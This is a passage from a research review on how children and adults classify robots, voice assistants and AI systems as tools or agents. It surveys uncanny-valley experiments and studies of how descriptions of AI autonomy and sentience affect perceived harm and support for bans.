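| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |

The children rated machines as smarter than cats but much less able to feel or choose, a combination that doesn't fit neatly into the old categories. But they rated voice assistants and robots much like phones and desktop computers, and it would be strange to say that children need a new basic category for a desktop computer.

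The study also tested whether growing up with voice assistants changes how children think, by checking whether children with more exposure answered differently. Exposure explained about 3% of the variation in how much psychology they saw in technology, and almost none for biology or intelligence. This is weak evidence, because two-thirds of the children scored 5 or more on a seven-point exposure scale, leaving few children with little exposure for comparison. The answers were also noisy. The researchers recruited families online and discarded 137 of 280 responses, and even in the remaining ones, humans averaged only 3.73 out of 5 on questions such as whether humans are alive.

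### Adults' ratings of minds and blame

The requirement that children keep these views as they grow up is harder to meet. In the Robovie study, 67% of 9-year-olds and 70% of 12-year-olds said Robovie had feelings, but only 43% of 15-year-olds did. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 US adults about Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, and asked them to rate Drew's mental capacities from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot). The robot averaged 2.19 among children and 1.79 among adults for planning, memory and similar abilities. For feelings, it averaged 1.75 among children but 0.34 among adults, close to the 0.29 that adults gave the toy bear.

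Adults, then, thought the robot could plan but not feel. They might differ from children because they are older or because they grew up without such machines. But Reinecke and colleagues also found that older children were more likely than younger ones to deny that robots have feelings. Those children were born only a few years apart, so a difference in the technology they grew up with seems unlikely to explain this.

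Real products get lower ratings than an imaginary robot called Drew. Ladak and colleagues had people rate 14 AI systems, all of which scored below an ant on agency. On a scale from 0 to 100, the systems ranged from 22 for a robot puppy named Jennie to 39 for Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock got 4 and an adult human 94. The scores of the three chatbots, ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, were statistically indistinguishable, and people saw slightly more agency in AgentGPT, a program that splits a goal into subtasks and carries them out. People rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel no higher than a rock's.

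These ratings suggest that US adults see AI as closer to a tool than an agent, but their judgments about blame fit that view less well. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a score combining the two, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car got 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, even though people saw far less agency in the car. Perceived agency predicted this score less well for AI systems than for the other entities.

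People may be treating the car as something between a tool and an agent, but there are more mundane explanations. A car can kill someone, so the question about harm makes more sense for it than for a program that plays chess. Some participants may also have blamed "the car" when they meant Tesla.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates played a game for a $20 prize. A robot called Robovie misjudged their performance and denied them the money. In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65%) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, less than they would have held a human but more than a vending machine. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield*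 (2012).

### Voice assistants and metaphors

The most direct evidence about products that people use at home concerns voice assistants. In *Voice-based agents as personified things*, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) surveyed two groups (853 and 435 people, aged 17 to 65) about Alexa and the Google Assistant. They drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between things and persons, and on his idea that people resolve doubt about a new object by either fitting it into an existing category or changing the category. Some participants saw the assistants as mere things, but most saw them as "personified things", which suggests that they still classed the assistants as things but gave them some features of a person.

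Etzrodt and Engesser call this classification fragile because it depended on how much agency and mind people attributed to the assistant. People who used an assistant one to one or had used one regularly classified it as closer to a person, as did younger and more introverted people. Familiarity may therefore make people less likely to see an assistant as just a tool.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how Americans picture AI in general, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 12,933 people to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the metaphor they thought best described how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20.

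People compared AI to many different things, most often a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%) or a brain (10%), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). A few compared it to a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

Cheng and colleagues then scored each metaphor for humanlikeness, warmth and competence. To score humanlikeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as humanlike. They scored warmth and competence by measuring how close the wording was to lists of warm or cold words and of competent or incompetent ones. Over the period, humanlikeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers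 and search engines. The share who compared AI to a tool showed no clear trend.

Warmth scores run from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise from a starting point near zero may be a small change. The scoring also misclassified some phrases, counting "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Random mistakes like these would make the averages less precise, but they wouldn't easily produce a steady rise.

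People who used warmer metaphors also trusted AI more. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. Warmth and competence were about as strongly associated with trust as frequency of use was, while humanlikeness had a weaker association.

These findings fit comfort with humanlike AI better than fear of it. Perceived warmth did not fall as humanlike metaphors spread, and people who used those metaphors did not trust AI less. We would have expected both effects if machines that seem partly human made people uneasy. People also don't seem to have warmed to AI because it impressed them, since they described it as less competent while developers were releasing much stronger models.

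However, humanlikeness alone doesn't seem to produce the comfort. Women and non-binary participants used more humanlike metaphors than men did, but their metaphors were colder, and they trusted AI less. The kind of person AI resembles, such as a teacher or a thief, seems to matter more.

Someone who trusts AI to draft emails after a hundred good drafts is being reasonable, so it would be going too far to call this complacency. The survey had no questions about fear or regulation, and people asked how AI works tend to describe what it does rather than how they feel about it. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause and effect, so people may call AI a friend because they already trust it. The survey covered mostly chatbots and image generators, and someone who has since handed a day's work to a coding agent might choose a different metaphor.

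### Unsure, or sure and in disagreement

The survey's twenty popular metaphors could mean that Americans are unsure what AI is, or that they are sure but disagree, with one person seeing a calculator and another a brain. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because each participant gave only one metaphor and didn't rate how well it fit.

There is good evidence that people classify the same robot differently. Kahn and colleagues grouped the 90 children in the closet study by their answers. One group of 29 largely credited Robovie with a mind and moral standing, averaging 3.9 out of 4 on questions about its mind and 11.4 out of 14 on its moral standing. Another group of 25, which included nearly half of the 15-year-olds, mostly did not, averaging 1.0 and 2.3. The study's overall averages partly reflect a mix of these two groups.

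Adults' ratings of the robot Drew have a similar problem. The average rating of its ability to plan and act was 1.79, close to "a little bit" (2 on the scale). But the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the average, was 1.29. If every answer had been either "no" or "a lot", with the same average, the standard deviation would have been about 1.47. So the answers were closer to a split between extremes than to general agreement on "a little bit", although some of the spread comes from differences between the questions, such as those on memory and self-control.

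Evidence that individuals are unsure is weaker. The strongest is that 38% of children wouldn't say whether Robovie was alive, but "half living, half not" can be a confident answer, and the new category hypothesis predicts it. Kahn and colleagues counted children who placed Robovie in between together with those who said it fit neither category, and we don't know how sure any of them were. They also scored undecided answers as "no" in the scales behind the four groups, so a hesitant child and a firm skeptic could end up in the same group. People's unstable classifications of voice assistants may also reflect individual doubt, but people can change their minds between situations and feel sure each time.

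The evidence seems to show more clearly that people disagree with each other about what AI is than that individuals are unsure. This makes it harder to argue that people fear AI because its category is unclear, since someone who is sure that AI is an agent, and fears it, may simply fear agents.

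## Laboratory experiments on humanlike faces and humanlike minds

Interviews and ratings can show how people classify a machine, but not whether trouble classifying it makes them uneasy. Researchers can test this experimentally by making a face harder to classify and checking whether people find it eerier. Most of these experiments used pictures of robots, computer-generated characters and people, so they concern the line between human and nonhuman, not the one between tool and agent.

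### The uncanny valley

The research goes back to a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, later published in an authorized English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for robots as the robots look more human, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Affinity then drops below zero and the robot seems eerie. It recovers as the robot comes to look fully human. The drop forms a valley on a graph of affinity against human likeness.

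An industrial robot arm sits near the start of Mori's graph, and a toy robot with a face and legs sits partway up the first hill. A prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints sits near the bottom of the valley. It looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, boneless grip. Mori thought that movement made the valley deeper. One robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile became creepy when it ran at half speed.

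Mori based the curve on examples like these, not on measurements. Some of the examples are also weak evidence about the effect of human likeness. He put corpses in the valley, for instance, but people have other reasons to dislike corpses, as Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) point out in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*.

Researchers have proposed many causes for the uncanny valley, and two matter most here. The older is category uncertainty. In 1906 Ernst Jentsch argued that people find a thing uncanny when they can't tell whether it is alive or human. The other is perceptual mismatch, in which some features of a thing look human and others don't.

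Category uncertainty and mismatched features often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone may be unsure whether a figure in a dark hallway is a person or a mannequin, even though none of its visible features conflict. A cartoonish face with photographic eyes has conflicting features, but nobody would mistake it for a real person. Mori's prosthetic hand seems to fit mismatch better, since the eerie feeling begins when the person finds out what the hand is, and they should no longer be in doubt by then. A supporter of category uncertainty could answer that this is when the categories "real hand" and "artificial hand" conflict, and an anecdote can't settle which explanation is right.

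### How a morphing experiment works

Many experiments use morphing, a way of turning one picture gradually into another. A typical one has five steps:

1. The researchers choose two pictures, such as a robot's face and a person's, and mark matching points on them, such as the corners of the eyes.
2. Software shifts the shapes toward each other and blends the colors. The result might be eleven images, running from 0% to 100% human in steps of 10.
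3. Participants see the images in random order and press one key for "robot" or another for "human". The software records their choices and how long they take.
4. The researchers plot the share of "human" answers against the share of the human picture in each image. The curve is usually S-shaped, and the category boundary is where it crosses 50%.
5. Participants rate how eerie each image is.

The boundary often falls between two images. Suppose 28% of answers to the 40% image are "human", and 68% of answers to the 50% image are. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at

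40 + 10 × (50 − 28) / (68 − 28) = 45.5.

An image that was 45.5% human would therefore be the hardest to classify, and people should take longest to classify images close to it. If category uncertainty is the main cause of eeriness in these faces, eeriness ratings should peak there too.

To measure eeriness, researchers often ask people to rate an image on scales between opposite words. *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect* (MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, 2016) used scales from ordinary to creepy, plain to weird, and predictable to eerie. Other researchers asked about familiarity or likability instead, which makes results hard to compare. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) reports that the field has no consensus on its theories or methods.

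Morphing also has a flaw that biases results toward the category-uncertainty explanation. Blending two very different faces produces blurred edges and doubled features. These errors are worst in the middle of the series, usually near the category boundary, so people may dislike a middle image because it is poorly made rather than because it is hard to categorize.

This problem affects the best-known evidence for category uncertainty. In 2013 Yuki Yamada and colleagues morphed drawn, stuffed-toy and real faces into one another. In one case, they morphed the cartoon character Charlie Brown into a Japanese man. People least liked the images they took longest to classify. But MacDorman and Chattopadhyay noticed that one of the morphed faces had two noses, and Kätsyri and colleagues report that two participants said they had judged the images partly by the "morphing noise".

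### The evidence against category uncertainty

Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed the experiments published by then, keeping 17 of 550 articles that met their standards. Only one of eight studies supported the simplest version of Mori's idea, that any way of making things look more human produces a valley, and that study used pictures of hands. In seven of nine studies, people simply liked things more as they looked more human.

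The review then compared the two explanations and found much stronger evidence for perceptual mismatch. All four relevant studies found that people sort morphed faces into two categories with a fairly sharp boundary, but neither of the two studies that measured people's feelings at the boundary found that faces there were the least liked. In support of perceptual mismatch, all four relevant studies found that a mix of human and artificial features put people off, and three out of four found that odd features, such as huge eyes, bothered people more when the face was more realistic.

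Category uncertainty's score of zero out of two is weak evidence, and it depended on the reviewers excluding two studies. They left out Yamada's experiment because of its morphing errors, and another, in which a face halfway between a goat and a human was the eeriest, because the researchers hadn't located the category boundary. Both exclusions seem reasonable, but counting the two studies would have made the score two out of four. The reviewers acknowledged that the evidence on category uncertainty was too scarce for firm conclusions.

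MacDorman and Chattopadhyay then tested both explanations in one experiment, with 548 undergraduates. They took or found photographs of six people, a dog, a parrot and four objects (a car, a camera, a washing machine and a water lily), and paired each photograph with a matching computer model. They laid each photograph exactly over its model and varied the photograph's transparency, which avoided morphing.

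Each pair had three series of images. In one, every feature became more real at the same rate. In the other two, some features became real before others, so a face might have real skin but computer-generated eyes and mouth. Each student classified images from three to five pairs as "real" or "computer animated", with three seconds for each answer, and then rated them.

The pure computer model was always the eeriest image, and students also classified it fastest and with the most certainty. If category uncertainty caused eeriness, the most ambiguous image should have been the eeriest instead. For human faces in the evenly blended series, the computer model was eerier than the most ambiguous image by a fairly large margin (*d* = 0.72).

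Mismatch increased eeriness, but not by much. Human faces were eerier when the eyes and mouth were less real than the skin (*d* = 0.26), and slightly eerier when the skin was less real than the eyes and mouth (*d* = 0.13). The effect was similar for the animals and close to zero for the objects. These figures average over mild and severe mismatches, so the worst combinations had a larger effect.

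The experiment is stronger evidence against category uncertainty than for mismatch. The pure computer model was supposed to have consistent features, yet it was the eeriest image. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay explain this by assuming that some features are harder to model than others, so even a "consistent" model contains accidental mismatches. That is plausible, since eyes are harder to model than skin, but they didn't measure it. The model might have been eerie for another reason, such as looking like a corpse, which they also mention.

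### The reply from defenders of the category account

The best reply came from Yamada's group. In *When categorization-based stranger avoidance explains the uncanny valley*, Kawabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2016) argued that difficulty in classifying something does not fully explain why people avoid it. On their theory, people avoid a thing when it looks so improbable that they have to put it in a new category.

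They support this with Yamada's experiment, in which people took a long time to classify a face halfway between a man's and a woman's but didn't dislike it. They suggest this is because everyone has met boyish girls, so the face belongs to a familiar category even if it takes a moment to decide which one, whereas nobody has met a real man with Charlie Brown's features. Likewise, a computer model of a face could be eerie because it looks like a real person who, improbably, has the features of a computer model. As the image becomes more realistic, it looks less improbable and less eerie, which matches what MacDorman and Chattopadhyay found.

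Kawabe and colleagues also cite findings that are hard to explain by mismatched human features. In one experiment, people found morphs between two kinds of animal eeriest when the morphs were most ambiguous. In another, people shown blends of a tomato and a strawberry were least willing to eat the ones they were least sure how to classify. The effect was stronger in people who generally avoid unfamiliar food.

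MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017), in *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*, answered that computer-generated people are hardly a new category. The students in their first experiment spent about 3.7 hours a week watching films and programs with computer-animated human characters, and another 4.5 hours playing games with such characters. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay also objected that Yamada's group had originally measured difficulty by response time but now said that response time didn't capture what mattered. If it doesn't, the theory needs some other test.

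They ran a new experiment with 74 students and a more realistic model of one woman's face. The half-real image was the most ambiguous (students called it real 54% of the time), but the pure computer model was again the eeriest. This result adds less than it seems to, because eeriness barely changed across the series with the better model, leaving little for either theory to explain.

The reply saves a category theory, but a different one from Jentsch's, because doubt no longer causes the unease. Someone could see at once that a thing fits no category they know, be sure of it, and find it eerie for that reason. This is close to Douglas's idea of an anomaly, and it also implies that the unease should fade as people form a category for such things.

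Burleigh and Schoenherr (2015), in *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, offer some support for this. They trained people to sort computer-generated creatures into two categories and varied how often each kind of creature appeared. How eerie people later found a creature depended partly on the categories they had learned and partly on how often they had seen creatures like it, so some of the eeriness may come from unfamiliarity.

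### Tests with real robots and very short glimpses

Kawabe and colleagues also objected that faces running from computer model to photograph cover too little of the range of human likeness. They said a fair test should include something plainly nonhuman. If every image already looks fairly human, the series might miss the valley.

In *Uncanny but not confusing*, Mathur, Reichling and colleagues avoided morphing artifacts such as double noses by using 182 photographs of real faces, 122 of robots ranging from very mechanical to very lifelike and 60 of humans. The 358 participants, at six universities in four countries, rated how human and how likable each face looked and sorted the faces into robots and humans.

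The researchers also tracked the computer mouse during the sorting. Someone who is sure moves the cursor almost straight to the correct button, while someone who is torn may drift toward "human", turn back toward "robot" and then change direction again. These movements measure doubt without relying on people to notice or admit it.

Mathur and colleagues found a clear valley and a clear boundary between robots and humans, but the valley was closer to the mechanical end than the boundary was. Doubt about whether a face was robot or human also didn't statistically explain the link between how human a face looked and how much people disliked it. Because real robots differ in many ways besides human likeness, the study can't identify the valley's cause. But it addresses the complaint about range, and it makes category uncertainty seem unlikely to be the main cause.

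Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, separated uncertainty from eeriness in another way, by showing half of the same faces for either a twentieth of a second or three seconds. The shorter exposure made people worse at telling robots from humans, so it raised uncertainty. But it hardly affected eeriness, which averaged 4.70 out of 7 after the shorter exposure and 4.59 after the longer one. The eeriest faces were also not the hardest to classify.

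If doubt caused eeriness, making people more doubtful should have made the faces eerier. But the study had only about 20 people in each group for the eeriness ratings and was designed to detect large effects, so it could have missed a modest effect of doubt.

### Nine theories in one experiment

Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine families of theories at once. They had 136 people rate 50 pictures of ten kinds. Some showed ordinary faces, cats and houses. Others were "Thatcherized" versions, which are upright but have the eyes and mouth, or the doors and windows, turned upside down. Participants also rated pictures of distorted faces, people with severe facial disfigurement, diseased body parts, and greebles, which are made-up objects that psychologists use to study how people recognize unfamiliar things.

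The table shows how much eerier people found the unusual pictures, on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether four of the theories predicted the difference. *Configural processing* is the theory that people recognize familiar things by the arrangement of their parts and find it eerie when the arrangement is wrong. *Novelty avoidance* is the family of theories that includes Kawabe's.

| Comparison | Difference in eeriness | Configural processing | Perceptual mismatch | Novelty avoidance | Category uncertainty |
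|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcherized and normal human faces | 49 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thatcherized and normal cats | 31 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thatcherized and normal houses | 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Larger Thatcher effect for humans than cats | 18 | yes | no | no | no |
| Larger Thatcher effect for cats than houses | 18 | yes | no | no | no |
| Distorted and normal human faces | 55 | yes | yes | yes | no |
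| Greebles and familiar things | 27 | no | no | yes | no |
| Disfigured and other human faces | 53 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Diseased body parts and human faces | 42 | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Effects predicted** | | **8** | **6** | **5** | **3** |

Category uncertainty comes last, but a theory's score is just the number of differences it predicted, because all nine turned out to be real. A theory that predicted every difference would have scored highest. The scores also depend on which pictures the researchers chose and how they interpreted each theory. For example, Diel and MacDorman say early in the paper that a distorted face could fall on the border between human and nonhuman, but they don't count distorted faces as a success for category uncertainty. Counting them would raise its score to four. They warn that the scoring is somewhat arbitrary and recommend looking at each result in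 detail.

The results for individual kinds of picture are more useful. People have no trouble classifying a diseased hand or a disfigured face, but they found both much eerier than an ordinary face, so things can be eerie without being hard to classify. But only novelty avoidance predicted that greebles would be eerier than familiar things, which favors Kawabe's group. Greebles were still less eerie than five of the other kinds of picture, and they were the only computer renderings in the set.

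The experiments on faces make it unlikely that uncertainty about a thing's category causes much of the uncanny valley. They are weaker evidence against the idea that anomalies disturb people. A face with real skin and artificial eyes is an anomaly, and people can find it eerie while being certain that it is computer-generated. Similarly, someone might be sure that a coding system is software and still be bothered when it seems to have goals. But the effect of mixed features was small for faces and almost absent for cameras and washing machines, so we shouldn't assume that it extends to software without a face.

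### Minds without faces

A text chatbot has no humanlike face to unsettle people, but it could still unsettle them by seeming to have a mind. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner tested that idea in three experiments, reported in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012).

In the first experiment, people watched a video of a humanlike robot, filmed either from the front, showing its face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and thought it more able to feel. In the second, which showed no face, people read about a powerful computer and found it more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act. The third used descriptions of a man, whom people found more unnerving if he couldn't feel than if he couldn't plan.

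Kätsyri and colleagues count this study as evidence for mismatch because people don't expect a machine to have feelings or a man to lack them. All four studies they counted on mismatch supported it, but that result is a little less impressive because this one was mostly about ideas instead of faces. Their classification also suggests that the same kind of conflict might arise from what people see and from what they believe.

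Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017) called this effect the "uncanny valley of mind". They had 92 people watch the same recorded scene in virtual reality, in which two digital characters had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. Participants were told that either people or a computer controlled the characters, and that the characters either followed a script or acted on their own. Those who believed they were watching self-directed artificial intelligences found the scene eeriest.

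The design is strong because the characters looked and behaved identically in every group, so mismatched features can't explain the difference. Doubt about what the characters were can't easily explain it either, since the researchers told people. The remaining explanations are harder to separate. People may have disliked the combination of "machine" and "sympathetic", or they may have felt that machines were taking over something that belongs to humans. They may also have been surprised by the claim about what AI could do in 2017.

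In *The uncanny of mind in a machine*, Markus Appel and colleagues (2020) report the experiments closest to the question of tools and agents. They described humanoid robots as tools, as agents that could plan and act, or as "experiencers" that could feel. As in Gray and Wegner's study, robots seemed eerier when described as able to feel.

The line between tools and agents depends on perceived agency, while the eeriness in these studies comes mainly from perceived experience. A coding system that works through the night on its own plan is much more like an agent than a simple tool is, but it doesn't seem to feel anything. A companion chatbot that says it is lonely is much less like an agent than the coding system, but should be eerier. If so, the uncanny valley of mind mostly concerns a different distinction from the one between tools and agents. These descriptions also didn't include a system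 that was half tool and half agent, so they can't show whether the mixture is worse than either alone.

Karl MacDorman makes the more basic objection that such studies don't test the uncanny valley. Mori's theory concerns how people react as a thing comes to look more human, but a computer described only in text has no appearance. In 2024 MacDorman published a meta-regression, an analysis that compares effect sizes across studies with different designs. Describing a machine as able to feel had larger effects on eeriness in studies where people had nothing to look at than in studies with robots or virtual characters. We would not expect this pattern if perceived feelings explained why humanlike robots are eerie.

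MacDorman seems right about faces. People react to a face within a twentieth of a second, which leaves little time to consider its inner life. But his objection only shows that "uncanny valley" may be the wrong name for what Gray, Wegner and their successors found, not that people are comfortable with the idea of a feeling machine. For the text systems that most people now use, reactions to descriptions may be more relevant than reactions to faces.

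The cause of that reaction is still unclear. One proposal is that people automatically empathize with things they know can't feel, and the conflict disturbs them. If so, more empathetic people should find such things eerier. Diel and MacDorman gave participants a 40-question empathy test and found almost no relationship between empathy and eeriness (*r* = −0.07). But their pictures included no robots or chatbots, so we can infer little from this about machines that seem to have minds.

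### From eeriness to risk and oversight

These experiments measured eeriness, not perceived risk. Mathur and colleagues, for example, asked people how pleasant or creepy it would be to ask each robot a question at a museum's information booth. A low score means that someone would rather ask a different robot, but it doesn't show whether they want the government to inspect the robot's maker.

Mori drew a similar distinction in a footnote, where he suggested that eeriness probably protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses and animals of other species, and not from distant ones, such as windstorms and floods. Many of the harms that people want AI rules to prevent, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, are more like the distant dangers.

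The experiments described here can't show whether eeriness is correlated with perceived risk or support for oversight, because none of them measured eeriness together with either one. The studies of faces measured only eeriness, warmth, likability and similar reactions. Eeriness also might not lead to support for oversight, since someone who finds a robot receptionist creepy can more easily stay at another hotel than support a law.

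To test whether eeriness affects support for oversight, researchers could tell participants exactly what an assistant can do, then have them use it with either a natural voice or a voice whose warmth doesn't match its words. They would then ask how eerie the assistant seemed, how risky participants considered it and AI in general, and whether they supported specific rules. If the mismatched voice made the assistant seem eerier but didn't change the other answers, that would count against any large effect of eeriness on support for oversight. If eeriness, perceived risk and support for rules all rose, the researchers would still need to check that the voice hadn't made the assistant seem less competent.

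Mori advised designers to avoid the uncanny valley by making robots only moderately humanlike, and offered a carved wooden hand as a model. Designers who follow this advice can make a machine less eerie without changing what it can do. If eeriness does increase support for oversight, a company could reduce that support by redesigning a face or a voice, without making its system any safer.

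## Experiments that describe an AI as more or less of an agent

Some experiments leave out faces and voices and change only the description of a machine. Researchers can then ask the same people how harmful they think AI is and whether they want to restrict it. In the largest set, Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults about Corion, the imaginary office assistant.

### Four versions of Corion

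The researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 other people to learn what the public means by autonomy and sentience and to test the descriptions. People mostly defined autonomy as independence, decision-making and control, and sentience as feeling and awareness. But they associated free will with both, so the two ideas overlap in most people's minds.

Each description had seven statements and a short story about a breeze that cooled Corion's room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on and dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The passive one stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the unfeeling one felt nothing. All participants then read about a workday when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

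Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 described Corion as having autonomy, sentience, both or neither. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements about AI in general, not Corion. Three were about harm, such as that AI may harm future generations, and three were about banning advanced kinds of AI.

The table shows effects as Cohen's *d*. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 come from the published *F* statistics, using the approximation *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*) for groups of about equal size, where *N* is the number of participants.

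| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy → harm | Autonomy → bans | Sentience → harm | Sentience → bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | up 0.28 | no clear change | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | not tested | up 0.32 | up 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | up 0.24 | no clear change | no clear change | down 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | up 0.11 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

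Describing the AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but it never clearly changed support for bans. The effect on harm shrank from one experiment to the next, possibly by chance, because the estimate from Experiment 1 is too imprecise to rule out a true effect of 0.11. An effect that size is very small. Someone who read about an autonomous Corion would give a higher harm rating than someone who read about a passive one only about 53% of the time.

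Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the description didn't mention autonomy. In that experiment, participants who read that Corion could feel also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. When the researchers stated how autonomous Corion was, sentience no longer clearly raised perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the sentient Corion in Experiment 2 seemed threatening because people assumed it was also autonomous. The results fit this explanation, and they suggest that perceived harm follows a different pattern from eeriness, which depended more on whether a machine seemed able to feel.

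The same explanation doesn't work for bans, because autonomy didn't raise support for them. The effect of sentience on support for bans was positive in Experiment 2, negative in Experiment 3 and absent in Experiment 4, so none of these results is reliable on its own. The difference between the effects in Experiments 2 and 3 is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance alone. Pauketat and colleagues mention two possible causes: ChatGPT had come out by Experiment 3, and that experiment's labels presented autonomy and sentience as separate, which may have clashed with how people think of them. When the researchers removed the labels in Experiment 4, the negative effect disappeared but the positive one didn't return.

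### Testing anomaly theory with the four versions

Experiments 3 and 4 can also test whether an odd combination of capacities makes AI seem more harmful. If *H* is the average harm rating for each version, the interaction is

*I* = *H*(both) − *H*(autonomous only) − *H*(sentient only) + *H*(neither).

Suppose the Corion with neither capacity gets a harm rating of 4.0 out of 7, autonomy alone adds 0.3, and sentience alone adds 0.1. If the effects are additive, the Corion with both capacities gets 4.4, and *I* is zero.

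Anomaly theory predicts a different pattern, which depends on which Corion is the anomaly. If people have one category for mindless machines and another for beings that both act and feel, the anomalies are the Corion that only acts and the one that only feels. If these both got 4.6 while the other two got 4.0, *I* would be −1.2. If people instead expect machines to have no mind at all, the Corion with both capacities is the greatest anomaly. If it got 5.0 instead of 4.4, *I* would be 0.6.

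Neither pattern appeared. The interaction was far from significant in Experiment 3 (*p* = .659) and Experiment 4 (*p* = .513). If the effects simply add together, about half of experiments like Experiment 4 would produce an interaction at least as large as the one observed.

Experiment 4 is a better test of the theory if the anomalies are the two mixed cases than if the anomaly is the Corion with both capacities. With its group sizes, the standard error of *I* is about 0.105 standard deviations, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. For that chance of detection, the Corion with both capacities would have needed an extra 0.29 standard deviations of perceived harm, nearly three times the whole effect of autonomy. The mixed cases would have needed only 0.15 each, because *I* counts their extra harm twice. The results make it unlikely that the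 mixed cases seemed more harmful by over 0.14 standard deviations, but they don't rule out a larger effect of combining both capacities.

An earlier experiment by Kitchens and Meier does not contradict this, though it may seem to. Pauketat and colleagues report that it found people were more afraid of an AI that could both think and feel than of one that could do only one of these. We would expect the same result if thinking and feeling each added some fear. Anomaly theory predicts that the two together add more fear than the sum of their separate effects.

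In Experiment 3, people who read about the Corion that could feel but not act saw less harm in AI than people who read about the Corion that could do both. This is evidence against the idea that strangeness makes AI seem harmful, because Pauketat and colleagues say that a machine that feels but can't act is harder to imagine than the other three kinds. Their example is organoid intelligence, which would run on lab-grown brain tissue.

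The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of anomaly theory. The researchers didn't ask participants how hard Corion was to classify, so we don't know whether the mixed versions seemed anomalous. The experiments also didn't include a plain tool for comparison. Even the passive, unfeeling Corion was a little like an employee: it had colleagues, got blamed at work, and had a boss who made it work overtime, and the description called it "themselves".

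*Robocalypse?* comes closer to measuring the discomfort of a mixed reaction. 163 German university students read about a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous VIVA felt more torn about it, but they didn't report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer significant once the researchers added a statistical control. Feeling torn about a robot also isn't the same as being unsure what it is, since someone can be certain that a robot is an agent and still have mixed feelings about it.

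### Why support for bans may not have moved

It is tempting to conclude from the Corion experiments that making AI seem more harmful doesn't make people want to restrict it. But even if perceived harm does increase support for bans, the expected effect was too small for these experiments to detect reliably. The calculation for Experiment 4 has four steps:

1. Autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations.
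2. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58. A person one standard deviation above average on harm was therefore, on average, 0.58 standard deviations above average on bans.
3. If that correlation exists only because perceived harm causes support for bans, and autonomy affects support in no other way, autonomy should raise support by 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06 standard deviations.
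4. The standard error of the difference between groups of 726 and 725 people is √(1/726 + 1/725), or about 0.0525. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.15, the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

The experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. To raise that to 80%, the researchers would have needed more than 8,000 people.

Autonomy had a larger effect on perceived harm in Experiment 1 (0.28), and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If perceived harm increases support for bans, we would expect autonomy to increase that support by about 0.14, which is close to the observed effect of 0.12.

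The assumptions in the third step are generous. People who distrust technology companies may both see more harm in AI and support more bans, which would produce a correlation even if neither attitude caused the other. The expected effect would then be smaller than 0.06 and even harder to detect. Autonomy also made people more likely to say that AIs deserve respect, which may have made some of them reluctant to ban such systems. That could cancel an increase in support for bans caused by perceived harm.

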